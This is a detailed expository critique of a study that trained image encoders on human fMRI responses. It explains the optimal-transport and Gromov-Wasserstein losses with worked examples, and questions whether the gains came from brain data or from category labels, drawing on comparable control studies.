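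### Matching pictures to responses

Training uses batches of 256. The graph network in Chen and colleagues' *Mind Artist* alternates between layers that pass information from picture to picture and from response to response, and layers that pass it between pictures and responses. Each item's embedding therefore depends partly on what else is in the batch.

The next task is to match pictures with responses. The method first gives every possible pair a cost, which is low when the picture's embedding xᵢ and the response's embedding yⱼ point in similar directions:

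Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cosine similarity(xᵢ, yⱼ)

It then uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that grew out of the problem of moving piles of sand with the least work. Suppose every picture has an equal pile of sand and every response has an equal hole to fill. A transport plan Γ lists how much sand goes from each picture i to each response j. The best plan minimises

Σᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε H(Γ), where H(Γ) = −Σᵢⱼ Γᵢⱼ log Γᵢⱼ

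while using up every pile and filling every hole. The first term is the total cost of the move. H is the entropy of the plan, which is higher when the sand is more spread out, and ε controls how much the spreading counts.

The entropy term makes the problem much quicker to solve, because the best plan now has a simple form:

Γᵢⱼ = aᵢ · exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) · bⱼ

Only the scaling numbers a and b are still unknown. Sinkhorn's algorithm sets a so that every pile is used up, then sets b so that every hole is full. Setting b slightly upsets the first condition, so the algorithm repeats both steps. Chen and colleagues run 100 rounds. Each round consists of multiplications and divisions, so gradients can pass back through them to the encoders.

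A small example with invented costs illustrates how this differs from picking the nearest response:

| | Duck response | Swan response |
|---|---|---|
| Duck photograph | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Swan photograph | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both photographs are nearest to the duck response, but the plan must also fill the swan response. Pairing each bird with its own response gives a smaller total distance (0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5) than swapping them (0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8). The plan sends 82% of each photograph's sand to the right response when ε = 0.1, but only 54% when ε = 1, the setting in the 2025 study.

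The plan is even flatter in a full batch. Suppose each picture has one perfect match with a cost of 0 and 255 wrong ones with a cost of 1. At ε = 1, the perfect match receives about 1% of the picture's weight, compared with 0.4% if the weight were spread evenly. The right match still gets the largest share, but the plan doesn't form one-to-one pairs.

Training adjusts the networks so that more sand goes to the correct pairs. The loss for this step is

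L_W = −Σ log Γᵢⱼ − 0.1 Σ log softmax(S)ᵢⱼ

where both sums run over the correct pairs and S is the table of cosine similarities between the outputs of the image and fMRI encoders. The second term is a CLIP-style loss. (The paper's formulas use the letter C for similarity in one place and treat it as a cost in another. Taken literally, this would favour the least similar pairs. *Mind Artist* defines C as one minus the similarity, which makes the formulas consistent, so it is probably just a slip in notation.)

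A pair is correct if the picture and the response share a category label. If a batch draws evenly from 150 categories, each picture has 1.7 correct responses on average, and about 18% of pictures have none. For *Mind Artist*, Chen and colleagues added a spare bin to the cost table for items with no partner, but their description of the 2025 method doesn't include one.

*Mind Artist* provides evidence that graph matching helps an fMRI encoder. CLIP picked the right name out of 50 for 24% of the reconstructed pictures when the system included an encoder trained this way, and for 12% without it. The test again used only one person and 50 pictures, so this was a rise from six correct to twelve. The comparison removed the whole graph-matching encoder, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from optimal transport and how much from training on category labels.

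### Aligning the neighbourhoods

The matching loss pulls pictures of ducks towards responses to ducks. It treats every other category as equally wrong, so matching a duck picture to a swan response is as much of an error as matching it to a truck response. If a network can learn from human brain activity that ducks are more like swans than like trucks, it must do so mainly in the second step, which compares the neighbourhood of each picture with the neighbourhood of its matched response.

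Chen and colleagues set the neighbourhood size to 20. A batch contains fewer than two correct responses per picture on average, so most of any neighbourhood comes from other categories. The neighbourhoods can therefore capture how categories relate to each other as well as how tightly each one clusters.

Choosing neighbours causes a technical problem. Taking the most similar item is an all-or-nothing choice, and a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the choice as it was, so there is no gradient to follow. The team used the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which adds random noise from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to every similarity and then takes the largest. As a result, item j becomes the neighbour of item i with probability

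exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ · xₖ)

where k runs over all the other items. The network uses the hard choice when it calculates the loss, but takes the gradient from the smooth scores, which do respond to small changes.

The rest of the step is easiest to follow with three objects. Suppose these are the cosine distances between a duck, a swan and a truck (the numbers are invented):

| | Duck–swan | Duck–truck | Swan–truck |
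|---|---|---|---|
| Image embeddings | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Brain embeddings | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The duck and the swan are the closest pair on both sides, but the image side barely separates them from the truck. If all the embeddings have length 1, the random choice picks the swan as the duck's neighbour 52% of the time on the image side and 65% on the brain side. The first part of the loss is the cross-entropy between the image side's choice and the brain side's scores, which is lower when the same neighbours are likely on both sides.

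The second part uses the Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance. Ordinary optimal transport needs a cost for matching a picture with a response, so both must be in the same space. GW uses only the distances inside each space. Let A hold the distances between pictures and B the distances between responses. Then

GW = min over Γ of Σ ½(Aᵢₖ − Bⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

where the sum runs over all pictures i and k and all responses j and l. If the plan matches picture i to response j and picture k to response l, the cost is low when i and k are about as far apart as j and l.

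The calculation for the example matches each object to itself and gives each match a weight of 1/3. The differences between the image and brain distances are 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3, and their squares add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.22. Each pair occurs twice in the sum (as duck–swan and swan–duck), which cancels the ½, and every term has a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The cost is therefore 0.22/9, or about 0.024.

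Now suppose training moves the image distances to 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. Every difference shrinks to 0.1, and the loss falls to 0.03/9, or about 0.003. The birds are closer together and the truck is further from them, which is the kind of change the method is meant to produce.

In this example, though, GW can tell a bird from a truck but not a duck from a swan. If the duck picture is matched to the swan response and the swan picture to the duck response, GW compares the duck–truck distance between pictures with the swan–truck distance between responses. The duck and swan responses are both 0.8 from the truck response, so the mismatch score is still 0.024. The other four ways of matching the three objects all confuse the truck with a bird, and each has a score of 0.038.

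The method needs a separate matching step because, by GW distance alone, the two spaces could have exactly the same shape even if every duck picture were matched to a swan response. An exact tie between correct and incorrect matchings is less likely with many objects, because each object has its own pattern of distances to the rest. But near-ties between similar objects would still be common, and noise in the scans could easily make the wrong match score better. The labels in the matching loss specify which responses belong with which pictures.

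The full loss for the second step is

L_GW = cross-entropy of neighbour choices + (100/W) × GW terms

where W is the number of correct matches in the neighbourhoods. The large factor offsets the small size of GW costs, which are squares of differences that are themselves only a few tenths.

The GW part of this loss is puzzling because, according to Chen and colleagues, it penalises only false correspondences, meaning links between a picture and a response from different categories. If the plan links the duck picture to the truck response and the swan picture to the swan response, the cost compares the duck–swan distance between pictures (0.4) with the truck–swan distance between responses (0.8). The most direct way to lower this cost is to push the duck and swan pictures apart, although the brain data indicate that they should be closer together. Training could also lower the cost by moving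 weight off the false link, which would help, but the formula alone does not show which effect is stronger.

Each update moves the embeddings, so the method recomputes the matches and neighbourhoods, then repeats both steps. The team reported results only for the two steps together. A run with the matching loss alone would have been informative, because it would still use the labels and brain responses without directly constraining the geometry between categories.

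### The brain side moves too

In brain-in-the-loop supervision, the brain distances come from the output of the fMRI encoder, which trains at the same time as the image encoder and on the same losses. Training can therefore reduce the mismatch by changing the output of either encoder. Vafaei and colleagues used a fixed brain target, so training could only change their vectors to match it.

In the duck, swan and truck example, the GW cost fell from 0.024 to 0.003 when the image distances moved towards the brain distances. It falls by the same amount if the image distances stay at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 and the brain distances move to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.6, even though the image embeddings have then learned nothing. A falling GW distance during training is therefore weak evidence that the image embeddings have taken on the brain's organisation. The fMRI encoder probably has much more freedom to adapt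 to the training data, because it has around 85 million weights against 0.4 million on the image side.

BrainSem kept its CLIP encoder frozen and trained only its fMRI encoder. Chen and colleagues plotted the 50 test pictures in two dimensions using raw fMRI responses, BrainSem's brain embeddings and CLIP's image embeddings. Only the brain embeddings showed a clear boundary between living and non-living things. The team wrote that it was unclear whether the boundary came from the fMRI signal or from CLIP's guidance. Grouping the training data by category could also have produced it.

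The recordings do contain some of this structure. For the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues calculated an RDM directly from the voxels, without the fMRI encoder. They reduced each person's responses to the 50 test pictures to eight principal components (the directions in which the responses vary most) and averaged the distances across the three people. The resulting RDM had separate clusters for living and non-living things. This makes it plausible that real brain activity contributed to the broadest division in the trained embeddings, but it is weaker support for finer distinctions, such as whether an owl belongs closer to a duck than to a bat. If training used a fixed RDM calculated from the voxels for the 150 training categories, only the image side could change.

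## What brain-in-the-loop supervision changed, and how it did on unseen categories

On the 50 categories left out of training, brain-in-the-loop supervision moved the embeddings of related things closer together and helped simple classifiers sort photographs into broad groups. The gains were large for CLIP and SimCLR and smaller for DINOv2. Chen and colleagues compared each trained encoder with its original version, so the gains reflect everything the training added, both labelled photographs and brain responses.

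### Larger encoders and broad groups

The team wanted a new kind of training because bigger encoders had not improved one-shot classification of broad groups. To test this, they picked one photograph at random from each category, fitted a logistic regression classifier to the embeddings of those photographs, and used it to classify all the others. They repeated this 100 times with new random picks.

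In the concrete version of the task, the classifier chose among all 50 categories, including sock, swan and owl. For the abstract version, Chen and colleagues merged 29 of the categories into eight groups: arthropods, birds, ungulates (hoofed mammals), home appliances, equipment, musical instruments, vehicles and clothing. If the only bird in the training set is a swan, the classifier has to group owls and ducks with it.

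Increasing DINOv2 from 22 million to 304 million parameters raised its accuracy on the concrete task from 74.94% to 85.87%, but its accuracy on the eight groups fell from 54.37% to 52.82%. CLIP's base and large models did not differ significantly on the eight groups (P = 0.30).

The drop of 1.6 points is small, but the drop may be larger on categories that have no example in the training set. Each group's example comes from a single category, so eight of the 29 categories have one. If every category had the same number of photographs, about 28% of the test would be easy cases, such as a second swan when the example is a swan. A model that got all of those right and guessed at random on the rest would score about 37%. The larger DINOv2 is better at recognising a second swan, so it has probably become worse at grouping an owl with a swan.

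Chen and colleagues conclude that the encoders fail to capture how concepts relate to each other, but a milder explanation also fits the data. With one example per group, the classifier does little more than assign each photograph to the example it most resembles. An encoder could encode that owls and swans are both birds and still do badly, if most of the distance between two photographs comes from colour, pose and background. The later gains support this explanation, because the training probably only rearranges information that the backbones already extracted.

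The team also compared each encoder's RDM for the 50 test pictures with the RDM from brain activity, which separates living from non-living things. CLIP's RDM had a visible cluster for living things, but SimCLR's and DINOv2's did not show the division.

### How the geometry changed

These are the main results for CLIP-base, before and after training. A range covers the models trained on different people's brain responses.

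| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score, 8 groups | 0.144 | 0.239 |
| Silhouette score, 3 groups | 0.044 | 0.127 |
| Correlation with WordNet, whole table | 0.64 | 0.69–0.70 |
| Correlation with WordNet, row by row | 0.70 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Agreement with human odd-one-out choices | 43.74% | 49.94% |

The GW distance between brain and model embeddings fell during training for both the 150 training categories (correlation with training progress −0.93) and the 50 unseen ones (−0.91). These correlations measure how steadily the distance fell, but not by how much. The result for unseen categories is more interesting because the networks could not have memorised pictures or responses that were absent from training. But the fMRI encoder was also changing, so changes in the image embeddings may not account for the whole fall.

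The silhouette score involves no brain data. For one photograph it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other photographs in its own group and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other group. The overall score is the average over photographs. It approaches 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap.

When b is larger than a, the score is the fraction by which a photograph is closer to its own group than to the nearest other group. CLIP's original score of 0.144 is what one would get if a typical photograph of a duck were 14% closer to the other birds. After training, the figure is 24%. With three groups (vertebrates, invertebrates and non-living things), it rises from 4% to 13%, so the groups still overlap a lot. After training, the eight groups were about as distinct as the 50 concrete categories had been before it,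 when those categories scored 0.231, though their score also rose with training.

Chen and colleagues plotted silhouette scores against GW distance for 20 models and found correlations of −0.966 for the 50 categories, −0.949 for the eight groups and −0.837 for the three. They take this as strong evidence that the better grouping comes from alignment with the brain. A similar plot for one-shot accuracy follows models through training. If the 20 models are also snapshots from training, the correlations are weak evidence about causes, because training changes both quantities and they would move together even if the labels produced all of the improvement in grouping.

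The comparison with WordNet shows a smaller change. WordNet is a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy by meaning, with "swan" under "bird" and "bird" under "vertebrate". The team found the shortest path between every pair of the 50 categories in this hierarchy and compared these path lengths with the similarities between the encoder's average embeddings for each category.

Chen and colleagues describe the models trained on brain responses as "highly aligned with WordNet" and write that models without this training "showed no such alignment". The second claim is wrong for CLIP-base, which had a correlation of 0.64 before the training. Squaring the correlations gives a shared variance of 41% before and 48–49% after, so most of the match with WordNet was already there.

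The broad groups in the silhouette and classification tests also come from WordNet, so most of the study's results measure agreement with one hierarchy. That hierarchy is a reasonable standard for birds or musical instruments, but the equipment group, which consists of an iPod, a bowling ball and a video recorder, is a less convincing picture of how people organise concepts.

Chen and colleagues stress that the hierarchy emerged without any explicit constraint to match WordNet. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, AligNet, which learns from human similarity judgements instead of brain recordings, also transfers conceptual hierarchies without explicit hierarchical training.

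The odd-one-out test is the best evidence of a more human-like geometry, because its answers come from people. The THINGS database holds 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 participants, who looked at pictures of three objects and chose the one least like the other two. For each model, the team found the two pictures with the most similar embeddings and counted the third as the model's choice. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time. CLIP-base scored 10.4 points above chance before training on brain responses and 16.6 points above chance afterwards, averaged over the three people who supplied the responses. After training, it also did significantly better than the large versions of CLIP, SimCLR and DINOv2 that had not been trained on brain responses.

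Two details make the size of this gain uncertain. THINGS covers 1,854 everyday objects, and Chen and colleagues do not mention excluding those that match the 150 training categories, so this was probably not a test on unseen categories only. They also measured similarity with the dot product, which grows with the length of the embeddings as well as with how closely their directions agree, so a picture with an unusually long embedding can end up in the most similar pair for that reason alone. Scaling all the embeddings to the same length might have changed CLIP's original score without any training.

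### One-shot classification after training

The team repeated the one-shot task with two to nine broad groups. The simplest version has only living and non-living things. The classifier might receive one goldfish and one snowmobile, and then have to sort some 66,000 photographs. A white owl in the snow would land nearer the snowmobile if background and colour dominate the embeddings, but nearer the goldfish if training has pulled animals together. CLIP-base gained 20.5% on this version, enough to beat unmodified models with 4.9 times as many parameters.

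The averages over all the versions are lower. The table gives them next to the gains on the out-of-distribution task.

| Encoder | One-shot gain (%) | Out-of-distribution gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-base | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| CLIP-large | 14.8 | 12.8 |
| SimCLR-base | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| SimCLR-large | 11.5 | 14.4 |
| DINOv2-base | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| DINOv2-large | 3.2 | 9.0 |

Chen and colleagues don't specify whether these gains are percentage points or relative increases. If accuracy started at 60%, a gain of 10.4 percentage points would raise it to 70.4%, while a relative gain of 10.4% would raise it to 66.2%.

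They are probably percentage points, judging by another result in the same paper. That result comes from a test of identifying pictures from brain activity, with three people and 50 pictures each, so the average accuracy can only change in steps of 1/150, or 0.667 percentage points. The reported gains over earlier methods, 7.34% and 26.67%, equal 11 and 40 of those steps, allowing for rounding. Relative increases would match whole steps this closely only by chance.

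The smallest DINOv2 model showed no significant average one-shot gain with any of the three people's brain responses (P = 0.28, 0.70 and 0.72). Of its 24 comparisons (eight versions of the task for each person), one had a P value below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. For the larger DINOv2 models, the change on the eight groups that motivated the study was significant with the first and third person's responses, but not with the second person's (P = 0.17 for the base model and 0.33 for the large one). So the paper's description of "consistent performance gains" across architectures is too strong.

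Some of the P values for CLIP are below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They were calculated by repeating the classification with new example photographs and the same trained encoder. This repetition rules out lucky examples as the explanation for the gain, but it does not show how much the gain would vary with other test categories, other people's scans or a new training run. The study has only 50 test categories and three people.

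It is also unclear whether training makes encoders worse at distinguishing narrow categories. Moving owls closer to swans in the encoder's representation could make the two harder to tell apart. Larger encoders were still better than smaller ones at the concrete task after training, but Chen and colleagues report no test of whether training changed accuracy on that task. The higher silhouette score for the 50 concrete categories suggests that they did not become harder to tell apart overall, at least for CLIP-base.

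### Extending a group to new members

The out-of-distribution task gives the classifier a little more help but requires it to extend a concept further. The classifier trains on five photographs from each of two categories, one inside a target group and one outside it, and then has to decide whether photographs from the other 48 categories belong to the group. For example, after training on ducks labelled as animals and airliners labelled as non-animals, it should label bowling balls as non-animals.

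"Out-of-distribution" here means that the test categories are new to the classifier. The photographs are ordinary ImageNet pictures, without the blur, noise or unusual styles that the term often implies. The team used 31 target groups and repeated each task 100 times.

Accuracy rose for every encoder in the table, and DINOv2 gained more than twice as much as it did on the one-shot task. Chen and colleagues interpret the gains as better robustness and a better grasp of high-level structure. This interpretation is more natural for groups such as animals, which has 15 of the 50 categories, than for some of the smallest groups. At least ten of the target groups have only two members. Some of these pairs are intuitive, such as swan and duck, but others are less so, such as grand piano and tambourine, mailbox and coffin, and airliner and canoe.

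When a group has two members, one goes into the training set, leaving one among the 48 test categories. A classifier that always output "no" would be right for 47 of the 48. Chen and colleagues give the chance level as 50%, which is correct for coin-flipping but too low a baseline here, unless they weighted members and non-members equally in the score.

The small groups also make it harder to infer conceptual structure from accuracy. Suppose the target is the swan–duck pair, the positive example is a swan and the negative example is an airliner. An encoder that places all animals close together will wrongly label goats and leopards as members. Stronger clustering of living things should raise accuracy for the animal group but could lower it for swans and ducks. The average over 31 groups hides such differences, so the gain of 9 to 14 points is good evidence that the embeddings changed in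 a useful way but only a rough guide to how they changed.

The one-shot task, the out-of-distribution task and the silhouette score also overlap heavily in what they measure. A simple classifier with very few examples does well when the groups form separate clusters, and the silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. Improvements on all three are therefore weaker evidence than improvements on three independent tests would be.

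### Why DINOv2 gained least

Chen and colleagues do not explain why the gains differ between encoders. SimCLR, which learns without text, gained about as much as CLIP, although one might expect encoders trained with language to gain more because captions already contain words for broad groups.

DINOv2 seems to have started with room to become more like the brain. Its RDM, like SimCLR's, lacked the division between living and non-living things. In the earlier comparison by Yang, Gee and Shi, DINOv2 and CLIP predicted voxel responses almost equally well. Small size alone doesn't explain DINOv2-small's result, since SimCLR-small is in the same size class and its average gain was significant for all three people.

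A better explanation may be that DINOv2 already places photographs of the same kind of object close together. Given one example from each of 50 categories, the large DINOv2 model classifies 86% of photographs correctly. The matching step in brain-in-the-loop supervision rewards the encoder for placing photographs near brain responses with the same category label, which should also pull those photographs towards each other. DINOv2 therefore has less room to improve. SimCLR has more, because its original training pushes apart photographs of the same category, such as those of different wolves.

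If this is right, much of the one-shot gain for CLIP and SimCLR comes from tighter concrete categories, and less from newly encoding what owls and swans have in common. Chen and colleagues could check by computing one-shot scores separately for photographs from the example's own category and photographs from other categories in its group. A gain only for photographs from the example's own category would support the explanation.

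The training settings might also matter. The paper lists one learning rate and one set of loss weights for all eight backbones. Embeddings from different backbones differ in scale and spread, so settings that suit CLIP may work poorly for DINOv2. Tuning the settings separately for each backbone could narrow the gap.

### Differences between people and brain areas

The average gains were similar whichever person's brain responses the team used. The reported standard deviations are at most 0.54 points for the one-shot averages and 0.9 points for the out-of-distribution averages. The three brains may share a conceptual structure. But all three models trained on the same photographs and labels, so the similarity could also mean that the brain responses contributed little.

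The choice of person made some difference. With CLIP-base and five groups, the P value was 0.0009 for the first person's responses and about 10⁻²⁶ for the third person's. Both tests used the same number of runs, so the third person's responses probably produced a larger or steadier gain on that version of the task.

The results do not show which brain areas matter, because the team pooled the voxels of the LOC, FFA and PPA for all the training and did not report results for any area alone. The three people's averages were similar even though each area's share of the voxels varied widely between them, which suggests that the exact mix is not critical. But the quality of the recordings may also have differed, and three people are too few to separate the two effects. A model trained on the early visual areas, V1 to V3, would have been a useful comparison.

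### Decoding and captions

Two further sets of tests involved reading meaning from the embeddings. In the first, the trained fMRI encoder converted a brain response into an embedding, and the team looked for the most similar picture among the 50 that people had seen in the scanner. The gains of 7.34 to 26.67 points over earlier decoding methods, two of which were the team's own BrainSem and *Mind Artist*, came from this test. The smallest gain amounts to 11 more correct answers out of 150.

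When the team searched all 66,067 test photographs instead, the wrong matches were often similar in content to the right ones. The brain response to a harp retrieved other musical instruments, and the response to a man lying in a hammock retrieved a child lying in a baby carriage. These results show that the fMRI encoder works well, but they are not evidence of better vision, because that encoder takes in a brain response rather than an image.

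Searching from image to image does test the image embeddings. When each result had to come from a different category, a search with a picture of a beer mug after training returned objects that resembled cups and jugs. Chen and colleagues give examples of this comparison but no score.

For the second set, the team trained a text decoder to turn embeddings into sentences. They connected CLIP-base to GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and trained the connecting layers on captioned photographs from COCO. They did this separately for the original embeddings and for those trained with the third person's brain responses. Then they reduced the embeddings of 13,750 test photographs to two principal components, picked random points on that plane, converted each point back into a full embedding and decoded it into text. They counted the text as consistent if it was closest in meaning to the label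 of the nearest real photograph.

Consistency was 15.9% higher on average after training. For instance, points near vehicles produced text about trucks, while the original CLIP mostly produced text without a clear meaning. Points halfway between two photographs also gave plausible results, such as a horse for the point between a vehicle and a hoofed animal.

The comparison on the plane has a weakness, because two components may capture much less of the original embeddings than of the trained ones. The perceptron compresses the embeddings and training clusters them by category, so fewer directions may be enough to describe them. A point on the plane would then be close to a real embedding after training but far from any real embedding before it, and the decoder would fail on the original CLIP even if its full embeddings were well organised. The team also drew points from −5 to 5 for both versions,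 although their scales may differ.

Other tests used the full embeddings, which avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues took the embedding of a man riding a motorcycle, subtracted "motorcycle" and added "horse", and the decoder produced "a man riding a horse". They also combined pictures of different animals on grass and got a sentence about animals lying in a grassy area. They show a few examples of each next to the original CLIP's output, but don't report how often the arithmetic works.

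## Brain data or category labels: what the comparison can show

Training on both brain responses and category labels made CLIP and SimCLR better at grouping photographs from new categories. Chen and colleagues credit the brain responses, but their comparison can't show how much each contributed. In similar studies with better controls, part or nearly all of an apparent benefit from human or animal data came from something else.

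### The missing premise

Chen and colleagues write that their method "effectively transferred human's conceptual structures to DNNs". The argument behind this has four steps:

1. After training, an encoder sorts photographs from new categories into broad groups better than it did before.
2. Activity in the LOC, FFA and PPA follows the same broad groups.
3. Nothing else in the training could have caused the improvement.
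4. The encoder therefore learned the groups from brain activity.

The first two steps have reasonable support, although DINOv2 improved less and the clearest grouping in the brain is only between living and non-living things. The weak step is the assumption that nothing else could have caused the improvement, because the trained encoders differ from the originals by an added perceptron and 206,848 labelled photographs as well as the brain responses.

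A label-only control (the same training with labels but no brain data) would test the assumption, as would a shuffled-brain control, which assigns the brain responses to the wrong images. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* reports neither control in the paper or its supplement, and its public listing shows only the version of 14 May 2025.

Chen and colleagues also write that the out-of-distribution gains came "without the need for extensive supervision labels". That is true of the final classifier, which trains on ten labelled photographs, but the encoder it uses had already trained on more than 200,000 labelled photographs.

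### How labels could produce broad groups

Labels for 150 separate categories contain no information about which categories belong together. Training on them can still indirectly lead an encoder to group owls with swans, because the encoder learns which image features to ignore.

Imagine an embedding with one part for the object and one for the background. These are squared distances between photographs, with invented numbers:

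| Pair of photographs | Object part | Background part | Total | Total with the background part halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White owl in snow, swan on a lake | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| White owl in snow, snowmobile in snow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Before training, the owl is closer to the snowmobile than to the swan. Training on labels rewards the encoder for bringing a terrier on a sofa closer to a husky in the snow, and the easiest way to do this is to shrink the background part. Halving that part divides its squared distances by four, which leaves the owl closer to the swan. The training contained nothing about birds, but the two birds were already similar in the object part, and shrinking the background part gave that similarity more weight.

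There is good evidence that ordinary networks have this kind of hidden organisation. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) compared three networks that had not been trained on brain data (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer) with the GOD scans of five people, pooling the LOC, FFA and PPA as Chen and colleagues did. It tested whether a change in the picture, such as from an inanimate thing to an animate one, shifts brain activity and network activity in corresponding ways. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is chance, animacy had the best score in the main analysis, at 0.39, and the next best property scored 0.52.

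Kamitani could also read animacy from DINOv2's embeddings with a linear probe. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues saw no living/non-living division in DINOv2's RDM. An RDM adds up differences along every direction of the embedding, so it can fail to show a division that exists along one direction.

The label explanation is even more plausible because the method matches photographs with brain responses by category label. Swapping the responses to the eight training pictures within a category would not change which matches are correct. The scans can therefore contribute information about categories, but hardly any about individual pictures. If the large fMRI encoder learned to turn each response into a code for its category, a brain response would be little more than a noisy label.

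### Controls that would separate the explanations

Each control in this table keeps part of the training and replaces the rest.

| Control | What it would mean if the gain remained |
|---|---|
| Labels only | The scans were unnecessary. |
| Shuffled brain responses | The relations between categories in the brain data were not the cause. |
| Random targets with the same statistics as the brain data | Any target with that average and spread would have helped. |
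| Word embeddings or WordNet distances as targets | Conceptual structure helps, but it need not come from a brain. |
| Early visual areas (V1 to V3) | The special organisation of the higher visual areas was not the cause. |
| Another person's brain as the test of alignment | The encoder learned something people share, beyond one person's quirks. |

Two of these need some care with brain-in-the-loop supervision. Shuffling should swap whole categories, so that all the responses to goldfish, for example, are relabeled as responses to trucks. Each category would then keep a consistent set of responses, and only the relations between categories would be wrong. Shuffling individual responses would also scatter each category, and a worse result might only mean that the training had become harder. Using WordNet distances as the target would give the encoder an unfair advantage, because most of the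 tests use groups from WordNet. Word embeddings would be a fairer choice.

In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) trained small networks from scratch to recognise 100 kinds of object. Early in training, they also trained one layer to match the similarities between V1 responses to 270 photographs. These responses were recorded from 392 neurons in three anaesthetised monkeys. The added training made the networks more accurate. When the networks were wrong, their answer was also more often in the right broader group, such as "mouse" for a hamster.

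The team then replaced the V1 data with a shuffled version, in which they reassigned responses to random pictures separately for each neuron. This removes all information about what the pictures showed. They also tried random numbers with the same mean and variance as the V1 data, and random numbers with a different mean.

| Target for the early layer | Mistakes within the right broader group |
|---|---|
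| None | 22.8% |
| Real V1 data | 23.9% |
| Shuffled V1 data | 23.9% |
| Random, same mean and variance | 23.7% |
| Random, different mean | 22.6% |

The network grouped related animals just as well with shuffled data as with real monkey V1 data, so the content of the responses cannot explain the grouping. Comparing only the first two rows would wrongly suggest that the network had learned it from V1. Accuracy was also similar, though slightly higher with the real data. Federer and colleagues suggest that the network learns from the target how widely to spread its activity.

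V1 is an early visual area, so it would be surprising if it contained a hierarchy of concepts. But when the team used recordings from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, which are further along the visual pathway, accuracy fell below the level reached without brain data. They caution that poor settings or differences in how the recordings were processed could explain the drop.

In some studies, the real data does have an effect beyond that of the shuffled control. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) tuned a vision transformer to attend to the parts of a photograph where people look, and trained a control model on the same maps of eye fixations but matched them to the wrong photographs. People look more at animate things than inanimate ones, by 0.077 on the study's measure. That difference was 0.021 for the original model, 0.025 for the control and 0.029 for the tuned model.

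Half of the apparent gain in animacy preference in Knights thus came from maps that belonged to other photographs. For the preference for small objects over large ones, mismatched maps accounted for about 40% of the shift. One likely reason is that people tend to look near the centre of any photograph, and a model can learn this from mismatched maps. The rest of the shift is good evidence that the correct maps mattered.

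*BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) compared brain data with a rich source of meaning as targets for fine-tuning a speech model. The brain data were fMRI responses from three people who had each listened to about 18 to 20 hours of stories. The other target was the internal features of LLaMA, a language model that had processed the transcripts. The researchers measured how well the speech model's features predicted fMRI responses to a new story. Tuning on brain data improved this by 12.5%, and tuning on LLaMA's features improved it by 11.1%.

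This comparison favored the brain data because the test was to predict brain responses. On a more neutral test, predicting word embeddings from the speech model's features, the two versions were level by the final layer. Vattikonda and colleagues see the 1.4-point lead in predicting brain responses as a sign that brain data may have more relevant semantic content than LLaMA. With such a small lead and data from three people, it is safer to conclude that the two were about equally useful.

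The same study also varied the brain region and the person. Tuning on auditory cortex alone (at most 2,700 voxels) improved predictions for the rest of the cortex by 11%, compared with 13% after tuning on the whole cortex. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on training with the regions that process meaning. If V1 to V3 worked nearly as well as the LOC, FFA and PPA in brain-in-the-loop supervision, it would be hard to attribute the benefit to the conceptual organisation of the higher areas.

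A model tuned on one person's brain also improved predictions for each of the other two by at least 7%, so some of what it learned was common to all three. Chen and colleagues report no similar test, but they could run one with their existing scans by checking whether training an encoder on the first person's responses brings its geometry closer to that of the second person's responses.

### False generalisation in brain decoding

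Brain decoding has also produced results that only looked like generalisation. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) re-examined two systems that predict CLIP features from fMRI and pass them to an image generator. The systems had produced impressive pictures with the Natural Scenes Dataset. With the DIR dataset, whose test and training categories do not overlap, the pictures still looked realistic but matched what the person had seen much less well. Even when the person had seen a plain geometric shape, the systems produced a realistic scene.

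The captions of the Natural Scenes Dataset form only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the test and training pictures come from the same clusters. When Shirakawa and colleagues removed a cluster from training, the decoder often placed none of that cluster's pictures in the right cluster.

The mathematics of a linear decoder explains part of this. Its prediction for a new brain response is always a weighted sum of the features it trained on:

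ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Here y₁ to y_N are the features of the training pictures, and the weights m depend on the new response. If the training pictures cover only a few directions of the feature space, every prediction stays within those directions. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, fixing it took more clusters rather than more samples from the same clusters, and the number of clusters needed grew roughly in line with the number of dimensions. By the same logic, the variety of the 206,848 photographs in brain-in-the-loop supervision is limited by their 150 categories, however many photographs each category has.

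A popular score hid the failure. In pairwise identification, the decoder only has to match its prediction to the right picture instead of one random alternative. For a test set with k equally large categories, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k) × q

where q is the accuracy when the alternative comes from a different category, and the decoder guesses when both pictures come from the same one. A decoder that can tell animals from everything else, and nothing more, scores 75% on a test set split evenly between them. With eight groups that it can tell apart perfectly, it scores 94%.

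Choosing the best of several attempts can also mislead. One of the two original studies had generated five images for each test picture and shown the one most like the target. Shirakawa and colleagues did the same with shuffled brain data and still got convincing pictures. *Seeing Without Seeing* describes the general problem: as a picture depends less on the brain signal, it drifts towards the generator's typical example of the category, and realism ratings still reward it. (*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) is a review of attempts to reconstruct what people imagine.)

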